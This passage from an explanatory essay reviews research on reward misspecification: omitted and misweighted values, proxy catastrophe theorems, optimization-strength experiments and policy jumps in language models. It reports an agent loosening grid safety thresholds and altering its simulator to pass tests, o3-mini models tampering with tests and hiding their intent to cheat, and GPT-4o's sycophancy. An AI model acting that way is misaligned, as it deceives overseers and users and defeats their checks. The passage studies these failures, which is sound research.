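In their example, a content recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of their levels may add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. In simulation, utility first rose and then fell below its starting point, and the same happened when the proxy used any other pair of attributes.

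Some made-up starting levels show why. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and nothing can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, all four attributes reach 5 and utility peaks at 20. The system keeps going because its proxy is still rising, and it stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1, diversity and well-being at zero, and utility at about 14.1.

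The proxy was good at the start. Under this constraint, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level, so revenue began with a sensitivity of 0.5 and diversity with only 0.07. The error was to keep the same proxy after the sensitivities had become equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who regularly switches to the most sensitive attributes can ensure steady improvement, up to a point. This requires a robot that wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react. A wasteful robot could give up a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. Alternatively, a robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, which would make every gain in a suitable proxy a true gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect such a robot to be difficult to build, because nobody has a list of the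 attributes it must leave alone.

### Values that are present but traded at the wrong rate

According to Cross and colleagues, Neth found this model insightful but too limited, because it covers only "subset proxies", which leave attributes out. A proxy may respond to every attribute and still be simpler than people's real values. Neth concludes that harmful proxies are a problem for applying decision theory in general. This makes sense because a utility function that someone can write down is usually a simplification.

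Cross and colleagues take up this suggestion with their tradeoff proxies, which change only the exchange rates between attributes. Human value and the proxy are different functions, U and V, of the same full set of attributes. Both are continuous and rise whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The theorem also assumes that the attributes can't grow without limit.

A proxy is catastrophic at level h if optimizing it brings expected human value down to h or lower as selection strength grows without limit, for every starting distribution and every kind of optimizer. The theorem is that a tradeoff proxy that is catastrophic at level h exists exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier is worth h or less to humans.

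One half of the proof uses the fact that an optimizer of V ends up on the frontier. From anywhere else, it could increase V by raising one attribute without lowering another. So if every point on the frontier has human value above h, no tradeoff proxy can push human value down to h.

The other half concerns a frontier point worth h or less. No feasible point is at least as good on every attribute and better on one, so with two attributes, the region above and to the right of the chosen point contains no feasible points. We can therefore draw a contour line of V, a line along which V is constant, that falls steeply to the chosen point, bends sharply there and continues almost level to the right. If the bend is sharp enough, the line touches the feasible set only at that point. If V's other contour lines are copies of this one, shifted diagonally, V has its unique maximum at the chosen point.

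The theorem is reassuring when applied to the 100-hour example. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, every point on the straight frontier is worth between 49 and 51, so no tradeoff proxy can lose more than 2 points, however wrong its exchange rate is. If human value is instead 2a + b, the frontier runs from 200 points at all-A to 100 at all-B. The proxy a + 2b selects all-B and loses 100 of the possible 200 points, which is the most any tradeoff proxy can lose.

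On a dented frontier, the earlier compromise that scores 45 on each value is worth less than either pure option, and no weighted sum selects it. However, a proxy that gives most weight to whichever value scores lower selects this compromise. If people really value the weighted sum, that proxy is the most harmful one available.

A *total* catastrophe, in which human value falls to the lowest feasible level, can happen only if the feasible set contains a point that is neither better nor worse than any other point on all attributes at once. Cross and colleagues give the example of a rhombus with corners at the top left and bottom right. Humans with one exchange rate rate the top left best and the bottom right worst, and a proxy with a different exchange rate reverses this. The triangle in the 100-hour example has no such point, because every plan on its frontier is better than leaving all the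 hours idle. The opposite extreme is a set where no tradeoff proxy does any harm, for instance because the agent can maximise every attribute at once. Cross and colleagues consider both extremes unnatural.

### The restaurant, with numbers

The restaurant agent from the same paper has a fixed budget. Better ingredients please the customers but leave money for fewer meals. At the far right end of the curved frontier, the agent serves as many meals as possible and customers get no satisfaction. Because that point is on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy leads a strong optimizer there.

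The paper doesn't specify the curve, so suppose it is the quarter-circle of radius 100 used earlier and that humans value meals and satisfaction equally. The best point has about 71 of each, for a total of 141. At the far right, the restaurant serves 100 meals with no satisfaction, which is 71 percent of the best total. If a meal that satisfies nobody is worthless, the true loss is much greater than the remaining 29 percent.

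An agent that maximizes a weighted sum with any positive weight on satisfaction never goes all the way to that end, because giving up half a meal there raises satisfaction from 0 to about 10. Even with weights of 0.9 on meals and 0.1 on satisfaction, it serves about 99 meals and keeps satisfaction at 11. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, satisfaction is 69.

A different kind of proxy does reach the end. One example is

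meals + satisfaction² / 400.

This score rises with both attributes, so it is a tradeoff proxy. The balanced point scores 83, and 100 meals with no satisfaction scores the maximum of 100. Because satisfaction is squared, the first improvements in it add very little to the score. Going from 0 to 10 adds only 0.25 points, while going from 90 to 100 adds 4.75. But people would presumably care most about satisfaction when there is least of it.

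On this frontier, the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely because its proxy has the wrong shape. A slightly wrong weight would be enough to cause this only if the frontier were straight.

### What the tradeoff theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't measure how far the proxy is from human values. V can be any continuous function that rises with every attribute, so the harmful proxy may be a slight reweighting, a drastic one, or something no set of weights could express. The theorem also concerns the limit of unlimited selection strength, and doesn't estimate how much human value an agent of ordinary strength would lose.

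Cross and colleagues study closeness in two other models. In one, the world has finitely many states, and training guarantees that the agent misjudges at most a certain share of them. If humans rate no state as perfect, a single misjudged state can cause a catastrophe. In their railway example, the agent agrees with humans about three of the four ways to set the switches but gives the crash a perfect score. If humans rate some states as perfect, the agent generally has to misjudge all of those and one more for a catastrophe to occur.

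In the other model, states vary continuously. No matter how strict the limit on errors is, some proxy stays within it almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst state, and an optimizer eventually finds that spike.

Reweighting can't produce such errors. Letting both trains go straight is both faster and safer than a crash, so it scores higher on every tradeoff proxy, whatever the weights. A small reweighting of bounded scores changes each total only slightly, so the limit on the loss, twice the largest error, is also small. The spike can exceed that small limit because its error, though confined to a tiny region, is nearly the whole scale.

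Cross and colleagues prove that a spiked proxy can exist, but not how likely it is. They describe it as not particularly natural, and expect that the most natural proxies would serve people well if training met a strict enough standard. Estimating the odds would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. They consider a distribution that favours simple functions, but the probability of any given function then depends heavily on the language used to measure simplicity. Weighted sums are simple in most languages, which might make a misweighted sum more likely than a spike, but no theorem in the paper settles whether it is.

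### How much a proxy has to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information about people's preferences a designer must put into a proxy before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. The proxy reward depends only on outcomes. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

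They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The first is a robot with a random, untrained controller, which will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises a *random reward*. It would rearrange the world to score well by an arbitrary standard, and the result is likely to be terrible.

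Their main theorem says that a proxy can keep performance above the threshold only if it carries at least

(1 / p) × D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the best chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a KL divergence that grows as the random-reward baseline gets closer to zero. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

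The factor 1/p is there because any one safe outcome the designer describes will probably turn out to be unattainable. The designer therefore has to describe about 1/p outcomes, on average, to reach one that is attainable. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of such histories.

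In one example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can patch any loophole after finding it, but there are too many to list beforehand.

A weaker agent needs less information. Marklund and colleagues also consider an agent that incurs a KL penalty for departing from uninformed behaviour. This agent follows the Boltzmann rule, with k as its "optimization pressure". Under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information allows some proxy to improve on uninformed behaviour if the pressure is low enough, a result they call Goldilocks' law.

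The main theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes that share a reward, but they still assume that different clusters are independent.

Weighted sums violate this assumption about as badly as possible. In the 100-hour example, anyone who knows the totals of all-A and all-B can work out both weights and then the total of every other plan. Suppose an objective has ten values with weights between 0.001 and 1, and the designer specifies each weight to within 1 percent. That takes about 85 bits, roughly as much as eleven characters of plain text. If the value scores are correct and non-negative, the percentage guarantee then means that an agent of any capability keeps at least 98 percent of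 the best total.

Those 85 bits cover only the weights. The designer must also specify the value scores, such as what counts as a satisfied customer or a safe grid, and that may well take an enormous amount of information. So the problem the theorem describes applies to defining the values and finding the missing ones, and hardly at all to slightly reweighting values the agent already understands.

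### From omission to reweighting

The proof that omitted attributes fall to their minimum depends on the fact that lowering them doesn't reduce the proxy. Lowering an attribute with a positive weight does reduce the proxy, so the agent continues only while the gain from other attributes is greater. On a straight frontier, a trade that raises the proxy once keeps raising it until the attribute reaches its minimum, but on a curved one the agent stops earlier.

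Suppose the recommendation system's designers include all four attributes after all, but give diversity and well-being less weight than revenue and engagement, which each have a weight of 1. Humans still value all four equally. The guaranteed share in the table comes from the ratio of the smallest weight to the largest.

| Weight on diversity and on well-being | Level of each | Utility | Share of the best utility | Guaranteed share |
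|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 19.97 | 99.9 percent | 90 percent |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 19.0 | 95 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 15.5 | 77 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 14.3 | 71 percent | 1 percent |
| 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 71 percent | 0 percent |

Leaving a value out is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. Here, the outcome worsens gradually as the weight falls, and most of the damage occurs when the weight is already far too low. If the four levels, rather than their squares, had to add up to a fixed amount, a weight of 0.9 would reduce diversity and well-being to zero, just as leaving them out would, although total utility would stay the same.

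When losses are unbounded, a tiny weight is still far better than none. For the two projects with logarithmic returns and equal true weights, the loss is 0.0004 points if B gets a share of 0.49 instead of 0.50, about 1 point if it gets 0.1, and about 5.5 points if it gets 0.001. If B gets nothing, the loss has no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem therefore doesn't apply to reweighting in general, although reweighting gets closer to the case they cover as a value's weight shrinks toward zero.

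An objective can also reward something that people don't value for its own sake. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent must pass through an instrumental goal, with a true reward of −1, to reach a terminal goal with a large reward, M. It then spends a very long time in a common state with a reward of 0 before it can try again. If a faulty proxy gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, an agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays there forever, even though M/20 is small next to M.

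For example, suppose M is 100 and the agent needs about 1,000 steps to leave the common state. Pursuing the terminal goal then earns about 0.1 per step on average. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step according to the proxy, but its true reward is −1. The percentage guarantee doesn't apply because the proxy makes a negative reward positive. The proxy's error is about 6 percent of the largest reward, but it is about 60 times the best average reward the agent could achieve, and it recurs at every step the agent stays there.

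## Experiments with changed reward weights

An agent that follows a formula exactly is easy to analyse, but a trained agent may never find the best policy for its reward. Two early studies, from 2022 and 2023, tested agents in simulated environments with deliberately incorrect rewards. Researchers have since changed the rewards of language models too, though usually without adjusting the reward weights.

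### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to do four tasks: control some of the cars on a road network, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, play the Atari game Riverraid, and give insulin to a patient with diabetes. They wrote a true reward and at least one faulty version for each task, with nine faulty versions in total. They trained agents on the faulty versions and scored them by the true ones. To vary the agents' capability, they mainly changed the number of parameters in their networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

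They sorted the faults into three categories. A *misweighting* includes everything in the true reward but changes the relative importance of its parts. An *ontological* fault uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of average commute time. A *scope* fault measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as traffic speed only near a junction.

| Fault | Faulty rewards tested | True reward fell | Behaviour changed suddenly as networks grew |
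|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The one harmful misweighting penalized lane changes too little. The harmless ones gave too little weight to gentle acceleration, to public health in the epidemic and to smooth movement in Riverraid. These results fit the theory that giving a value the wrong weight usually leads to better outcomes than leaving it out, since two of the harmful ontological faults are in effect omissions. One ignores the political backlash against restrictions, and the other ignores what the diabetes treatment costs the patient.

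Nine rewards are too few to establish the pattern, though. If the five harmful faults were spread at random over the nine rewards, the four misweightings would include at most one of them about one time in six. "Too small a penalty" could mean anything from a slight reduction to an almost complete one, so we can learn little from the count about slight reweightings.

The number of harmful misweightings also depends on how one measures capability. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm under the misweighted reward, but longer training did. The true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. If this case is included, the count would be two out of four.

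Misweighting looks even worse in a separate exercise, in which one of the researchers labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic and left out the ambiguous ones. In the two traffic tasks with misweighted rewards, 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 policies were labelled problematic, although the summary of the nine rewards lists one of these misweightings as harmless. The labels depended on how a policy's true reward compared with that of other policies, so a policy could be labelled problematic even if true reward didn't generally fall as networks grew.

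### Sudden changes without a change in weights

The clearest sudden change in the study came from an ontological fault. An agent controls a car that is joining a highway and is rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stop the car on the ramp. This raises the average speed because the cars already on the highway far outnumber the stopped car and no longer have to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car stay stuck.

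The small and large networks had the same reward. The larger ones settled on a plan that the faulty reward favoured and that the smaller ones had not found or could not carry out. This resembles the earlier case in which one option improves more than the others and overtakes them while the weights stay fixed. It shows that growing capability can produce an abrupt change, but not that it makes an agent more sensitive to its weights. To test sensitivity, Pan and colleagues would have needed to compare agents of the same size trained with different weights, then repeat this at other sizes.

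The researchers tested whether software could detect problematic policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. One measure was how often the software gave a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. A detector based on the average difference in actions scored 81 and 89 percent on the two misweighted traffic tasks, and 75, 53 and 45 percent on the other three tasks. Misweighted agents were therefore relatively easy to detect with this method, at least in a small sample. Another detector did much better on the epidemic task, but every detector fell below 60 percent on at least one task.

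### Rewards blended in steps

Karwowski and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, varied both the reward and the strength of optimization. They generated environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states, and drew two random reward functions for each. One served as the true reward, and they blended the other into it:

proxy = (1 − t) × true reward + t × other reward.

Each run used ten proxies, with t between 0 and 1, and computed policies for each proxy at 27 levels of optimization strength. The runs used either the Boltzmann rule or a bonus for randomness, and solved for the policies numerically instead of training a network. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as the agent optimized the proxy more strongly.

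Blending differs slightly from reweighting. At t = 0.1, the proxy gives a weight of 0.1 to something that doesn't matter under the true reward, which is the reverse of omitting a value. If one instead treats the time spent in each state as a separate value, blending changes every state's weight, some slightly and others from positive to negative.

The figure of 19.3 percent includes proxies that were almost unrelated to the true reward and counts every fall, however small, so it does not estimate how often a slight error in the weights does serious harm. Falls were less common when the proxy was closer to the true reward, and less severe when the agent discounted future rewards more heavily.

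### Why the true reward rises and then falls

In their explanation, Karwowski and colleagues picture optimization as a path through the flat-sided set of occupancy measures. The path always climbs the proxy reward as steeply as possible. In the interior, it heads straight in the proxy's direction, so the true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a side, it can go no further in that direction, so it follows the side instead. The proxy still rises, but the true reward may now fall.

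The 100-hour example shows both stages. Suppose the true weights are 0.51 on A and 0.49 on B, and the proxy weights are reversed. The agent starts with 20 hours on each project and 60 hours idle, which gives a true total of 20.

1. The agent puts its idle hours to use, slightly favouring B, until it reaches the frontier at about 49.4 hours on A and 50.6 on B. The true total rises to 49.99.
2. It then slides along the frontier to all-B. The proxy total rises from 50.01 to 51, and the true total falls to 49.

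The fall in the true reward is tiny compared with the rise before it. On a frontier with several sides, the path turns at each new side. Each turn points it further from the proxy's own direction, so the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance and the true reward is more likely to fall. Stronger optimization therefore carries a greater risk.

The same picture explains why the best policy switches to another corner when the angle between two rewards reaches a threshold. (The angle ignores differences between rewards that affect every policy equally, so it is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way.) In the example, the true weights are about 1.1 degrees from the switching point, and the proxy is past that point, 2.3 degrees from the true weights. If the true weights were 0.80 and 0.20, the switching point would be 31 degrees away. The threshold depends on how close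 the true weights are to a tie, so no single threshold applies to all rewards.

### Stopping before the fall

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when the agent should stop optimizing the proxy. The designer must know an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the agent is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward is at most φ + θ. The true reward is certain to keep rising if this sum is below 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ is greater than sin θ. Since cos φ equals the proxy's gain per unit of distance divided by the proxy's magnitude, the agent should stop as soon as this ratio falls below sin θ.

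When θ is 2.3 degrees, sin θ is 0.04. In the example, the gain is 1, the highest possible value, until the agent reaches the frontier. Along the frontier the gain is only 0.02, less than sin θ, so the agent stops there with its hours almost evenly divided. It scores 49.99 out of a possible 51 points, instead of the 49 it would get from all-B. If the proxy's weights had been right, the agent would have lost about 1 point by stopping.

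In the simulations, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it also made agents give up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule is pessimistic because it stops the agent as soon as *any* reward within the permitted angle θ would fall, even if almost all the others would keep rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small, but if the designer sets θ too low, the rule may give no protection at all.

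### A theory for language models

The main theoretical work on this problem in language models is *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025). Xu treats text generation as a series of choices, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). He then examines when a small change in the reward leads to only a small change in the best policy.

His starting point is reassuring. Let Q(s, a) be the highest total reward the model can still earn after choosing action a in state s. If the reward changes by at most d at every step, no Q value changes by more than

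d / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. The division by 1 − γ allows for the same change recurring at every later step. With γ = 0.9, a reward change of up to 0.01 can change a Q value by up to 0.1.

Xu proves that the best policy is also continuous if every state has exactly one best action, both under the original reward and under all sufficiently similar ones. A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, with no gradual steps between them, so a continuous best policy doesn't change at all across these rewards. The safety margin follows from the limit on Q values. If the best action's Q value is at least m higher than any other action's in every state, a reward change smaller than m × (1 − γ) / 2 leaves the best policy unchanged. With a lead of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the change must be smaller than 0.005 per step.

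Ties remove this margin. Xu proves that if finitely many actions, but at least two, tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the choice:

1. Take the Q values as they are and raise one of the tied actions by a tiny amount e.
2. Work backwards to find the reward function for which the new Q values are correct.
3. This reward function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ) × e at any step.
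4. The raised action is now the only best one, however small e is.

Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't prevent the jump. If a policy divides its probability equally among n tied actions, breaking the tie moves (n − 1)/n of that probability to the winning action, which is half for two actions and 90 percent for ten.

Xu says ties should be common in language because many phrasings are equally good and a reward for correct final answers gives every correct solution the same score. But a switch between two equally good phrasings may not matter. The theorem applies equally to replacing a word with its synonym and replacing an honest strategy with a deceptive one, so it doesn't show that the jumps are harmful.

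Another limitation for the amplification argument is that the proof allows changes to the reward of any action in any state, and reweighting can't make all of those changes. Two responses with the same score on every value tie at all weights. Reweighting can break a tie only between responses with equal totals but different value scores, as with all-A and all-B at equal weights.

### From several rewards to one

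Developers often train a model on several classes of prompts, such as maths, coding and safety, with a separate reward model for each. Xu represents the combined effect by an *effective reward*:

R(s, a) = w₁(s) × R₁(s, a) + w₂(s) × R₂(s, a) + …

The effective reward is a weighted sum of the rewards from several reward models. The weights depend on the state, because the safety reward should count more when a prompt looks dangerous. The results for a single reward then apply to the effective reward. A small change in one reward model can break a tie between actions and change which one is best.

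In these results the weights stay fixed and the reward models change, so the results concern errors in the value scores, not in the value weights. But the continuity results carry over to weights fairly easily. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, swapping weights of 0.51 and 0.49 changes the effective reward by at most 0.02 at any step.

The weights in this formula describe how a model might combine its rewards internally, so a developer can't set them directly, but the developer does choose the mixture of prompts. Xu notes that if every class contained the same prompts, weights equal to the mixture proportions would give the best policy for the training objective. More generally, if we count the whole response as one action, the right weight for each reward is the probability that the prompt came from that reward's class.

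Suppose a mixture changes from 51 percent safety prompts and 49 percent general prompts to 49 percent safety and 51 percent general. For a prompt that is equally common in both classes, the weight on safety falls from 0.51 to 0.49. For a prompt that is 99 times as common in the safety class, the weight stays at about 0.99. A small change in the mixture therefore mainly affects ambiguous prompts.

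### What an entropy bonus does

Xu proves that an *entropy bonus* restores continuity. Entropy is highest when a policy spreads its probability evenly over the available actions. If training adds α times the entropy to the reward, the best policy follows the Boltzmann rule with k = 1/α, so a slight advantage for one of several tied actions shifts the probabilities only slightly. By his theorem, the amount of probability that can move in any state is at most

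(largest change in the reward) / (2 × α × (1 − γ)).

The 100-hour example involves a single decision, so γ is 0, and swapping the weights changes each total by 2 points. The limit is therefore 1/α, or k, while the exact change found earlier is tanh(k). At k = 0.01, both are about 0.01. At k = 5, the actual change is almost 1, but the limit is 5, which offers no protection because a probability can't change by more than 1.

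An entropy bonus removes the mathematical discontinuity, but behaviour may still change almost completely unless the bonus is large compared with the change in reward. Xu points out that a large bonus makes a model less decisive, and that the model may produce subtly false answers more often if the reward penalises them too lightly.

### The perturbation experiments

To test the theory, Xu trained versions of a 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, that handles both text and images. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general requests, with a reward model for each class. He compared three trained models:

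| Model | Reward models | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model-1 | Original set | Original set |
| Model-2 | Slightly modified safety reward, the other two unchanged | Same as Model-1 |
| Model-3 | Same as Model-1 | About 200 ambiguous prompts removed |

Human annotators had found the 200 prompts hard to classify as either unsafe or normal. Xu tested all three models on safety and human-values benchmarks unlike the training data. He charts the scores and describes "significant and widespread performance shifts" between Model-1 and Model-2, and a large difference between Model-1 and Model-3.

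The result of removing the ambiguous prompts is more relevant here, because the balance between rewards should matter most for those prompts. But neither comparison changed a weight directly. Xu calls the change to the safety reward slight but does not give its size, so it is unclear how much the training amplified it.

Chance is another possible explanation. Xu notes that noise in training commonly makes repeated runs differ, and he describes only one model for each condition. Without several runs of Model-1, we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the changed reward. He acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic, quantitative testing.

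### Small reward differences during training

The training settings suggest how a slight change could have a large effect even before a model reaches the best policy. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the algorithm normalised their rewards within the group. The usual method is to subtract the group's average reward and divide by its standard deviation.

Suppose four of the eight responses are thorough, four are brief, and all are otherwise equally good. With weights of 0.51 on thoroughness and 0.49 on brevity, the rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, which normalise to +1 and −1. Weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999 give the same normalised rewards, so the push towards thoroughness is just as strong. Swapping the weights pushes equally strongly towards brevity. As with best-of-n, only the ranking of the responses matters in this case.

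The effect is much weaker if the responses also differ in another way that strongly affects their reward. Suppose half of the thorough responses and half of the brief ones contain a serious error and get a reward of zero. The normalised rewards are then about +1.04 and +0.96 for the responses without the error and −1 for those with it. The model learns mostly to avoid the error, and the weights on thoroughness and brevity hardly matter. A small reweighting therefore has the most influence on prompts where the model's responses are already equally good in other respects.

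It also matters when the training algorithm applies the weights. *Advantage* measures how much better an action turned out than expected. Suppose an action has an advantage of +10 on objective A and −9 on objective B, each weighted 0.5. Most algorithms immediately add the weighted values, which gives +0.5 and discards nearly all the information. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in simulated control tasks, objectives pushed in opposite directions in 36 to 53 percent of training steps, and applying the weights early removed 60 to 65 percent of the combined signal.

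The training algorithm limits how far one round of updates can change an action's probability. The paper's alternative applies this limit to each objective separately, and only then applies the weights. Suppose the limit is 20 percent and the action's probability has already risen by 30 percent. With early weighting, the total advantage is positive, so the limit blocks any further increase. With late weighting, the limit blocks only A's upward push, so B's downward push lowers the probability again. Two agents with the same rewards and weights can therefore learn differently, which makes the effect of a reweighting harder to predict from the weights alone.

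### Other findings read as policy jumps

Xu also applies his theory to other researchers' experiments. These show that changing a reward can greatly change a model's behaviour, but most of them concern rewards that left something out, and none was designed to find a jump.

In one case, researchers trained OpenAI's o3-mini models on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the code passed its tests. The models learned to tamper with the tests, and the rate of attempted cheating rose to nearly 80 percent. A grader that penalised tampering prevented this. When researchers instead penalised models whose written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat, the models cheated somewhat less but learned to hide their intention. Xu interprets this as a jump from open to concealed deception but concedes that nobody knows how large the change in the reward was.

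In another case, a model was trained on human preferences. Human evaluators then rated its answers 9.4 points higher, but the answers' true quality fell by 1.8 points. The model had become more persuasive but not more accurate. The evaluators' ratings are a proxy that measures the wrong thing, whatever weight they are given.

A third case is more useful because it includes models of different sizes. Fu and colleagues, whose 2025 results Xu reproduces, trained models to reason better by rewarding correct answers. The reward did not depend on whether the models followed instructions about matters such as length, format or language. All figures are percentages averaged over five sets of maths problems, measured before and after training.

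| Model | Responses that follow every instruction | Average share of instructions followed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 to 9.5 | 27.3 to 24.0 | 1.2 to 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 to 10.5 | 33.1 to 27.3 | 13.6 to 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 to 8.3 | 23.3 to 21.3 | 18.9 to 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 to 7.9 | 23.5 to 22.6 | 20.7 to 32.6 |

Instruction-following got worse in every model, but mostly by a few points, which hardly looks like a sharp drop. In both families, the larger model lost more than the smaller one on the strict measure in the first column, but on the more lenient measure the larger maths model lost less. The reward gave instruction-following no weight, so even a consistent pattern would have been evidence about omitting a value rather than slightly changing its weight.

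Aggarwal and Welleck's work on the length of a model's reasoning comes closer to an experiment with weights. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for every token by which the reasoning misses a requested length. The models learned to control the length of their reasoning. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, and a correct answer that misses it by more than about 3,300 tokens scores lower than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. The penalty can therefore outweigh correctness, although Xu presents it as a small "tie-breaker" that selects among equally correct answers.

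To identify a jump in behaviour, researchers would have to change the reward in small steps and look for a step that changes behaviour far more than the others. Comparing two widely separated rewards can't show whether behaviour jumped or changed steadily between them.

### Changing the mixture

Changing the mixture of training data or reward signals is closer to what developers do in practice. Liang and colleagues (2025) trained models that handle text and images on several datasets, each with its own reward, and varied the mixture. Leaving out a single dataset, such as one of science questions, caused large and uneven changes in performance on the other tests. Xu calls this suggestive evidence, not proof, because it is unclear whether the effective reward changed a little or a lot. Removing a dataset also reduces its share of the mixture to zero, which is again closer to omission than to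 reweighting.

The best-known case from a deployed product is OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Xu mentions it as an example of a sudden shift in style. OpenAI said it had added new reward signals that together weakened the influence of its main one.

This resembles the worry about weights more closely than the cheating experiments do, because the main signal was still present and had only lost influence. But it was not a pure reweighting, because a new signal was added. Suppose three signals have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and a new one takes a fifth of the total. The old weights fall to 0.48, 0.16 and 0.16, so their ratios to each other stay the same. Only the new signal gains influence, and the percentage guarantee does not cover an increase from zero, which is infinitely large in proportion.

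The case shows that developers can shift the balance between rewards without intending the behaviour that follows. It doesn't show amplification, because OpenAI compared a model before and after an update, and the flattery may have grown in proportion to the weight on the new signals or appeared suddenly at some threshold.

### What a test of premise 4 would need

None of these experiments tests premise 4 in a language model by varying the reward weights and the model's capability together. Pan and colleagues varied capability under fixed faulty rewards. Xu varied a reward model and the training data at a single model size. Lu and Jiang changed weights during training and used models of several sizes, but they wanted to explain why some objectives lose out, not to compare how sharply different models respond to the same reweighting.

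The simulations by Karwowski and colleagues come closest to testing how small weight changes affect stronger optimizers, since they combine ten proxies with 27 levels of optimization strength. Their main result is how often the true reward falls. The same design could show how far the policy moves from one proxy to the next, and whether that distance grows with stronger optimization.

A direct test on language models could train three sizes from the same family with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 on two rewards, and again with the weights swapped. Each size would need perhaps five runs per setting, or 30 in total, to separate the effect of the weights from chance. If premise 4 is right, the difference between the two settings, beyond the ordinary difference between repeated runs, should be greater in larger models.

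A single pair of weight settings could easily miss the effect, because a strong optimizer responds only near a switching point, and nobody knows in advance where that is. With eleven settings from 0 to 1, the test would take 165 runs, and steps of 0.1 would still be coarse. Researchers would also have to vary the KL penalty at a fixed model size, to test whether stronger selection makes the response sharper, and vary model size at a fixed penalty, to test whether a more capable model makes the response larger.

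## Whether trained AI systems maximise a weighted sum

Premise 1 of the amplification argument is that a trained AI system maximises a weighted sum of its own values. This is harder to establish than the presence of a weighted reward in the training script. There are theoretical reasons to expect a coherent agent to maximise such a sum. The evidence from language models mostly shows that their rankings are fairly consistent, and there is much less evidence that they act to bring about what they rank highest.

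### Why a coherent agent might add up its values

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a society should combine its members' interests. It makes three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. We can then give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.
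2. Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

The conclusion is that society's utility is a weighted sum of the people's utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. If society must also prefer any gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody, we can choose weights that are all positive.

The theorem also applies to a single agent with several values, with each value taking the place of a person. In the 100-hour example, a fair coin toss between all-A and all-B has an expected score of 50 on each value, the same as the even split. The agent is therefore indifferent between the toss and the split, by the third assumption. The toss is worth the average of all-A and all-B, by the second assumption, so the even split must be worth that average too, which is what a weighted sum gives it.

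Someone who cares about fairness may reject the third assumption, because a coin toss sends all the medicine to one town. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that fairness is then another value, and that the coin toss and the split differ in fairness.

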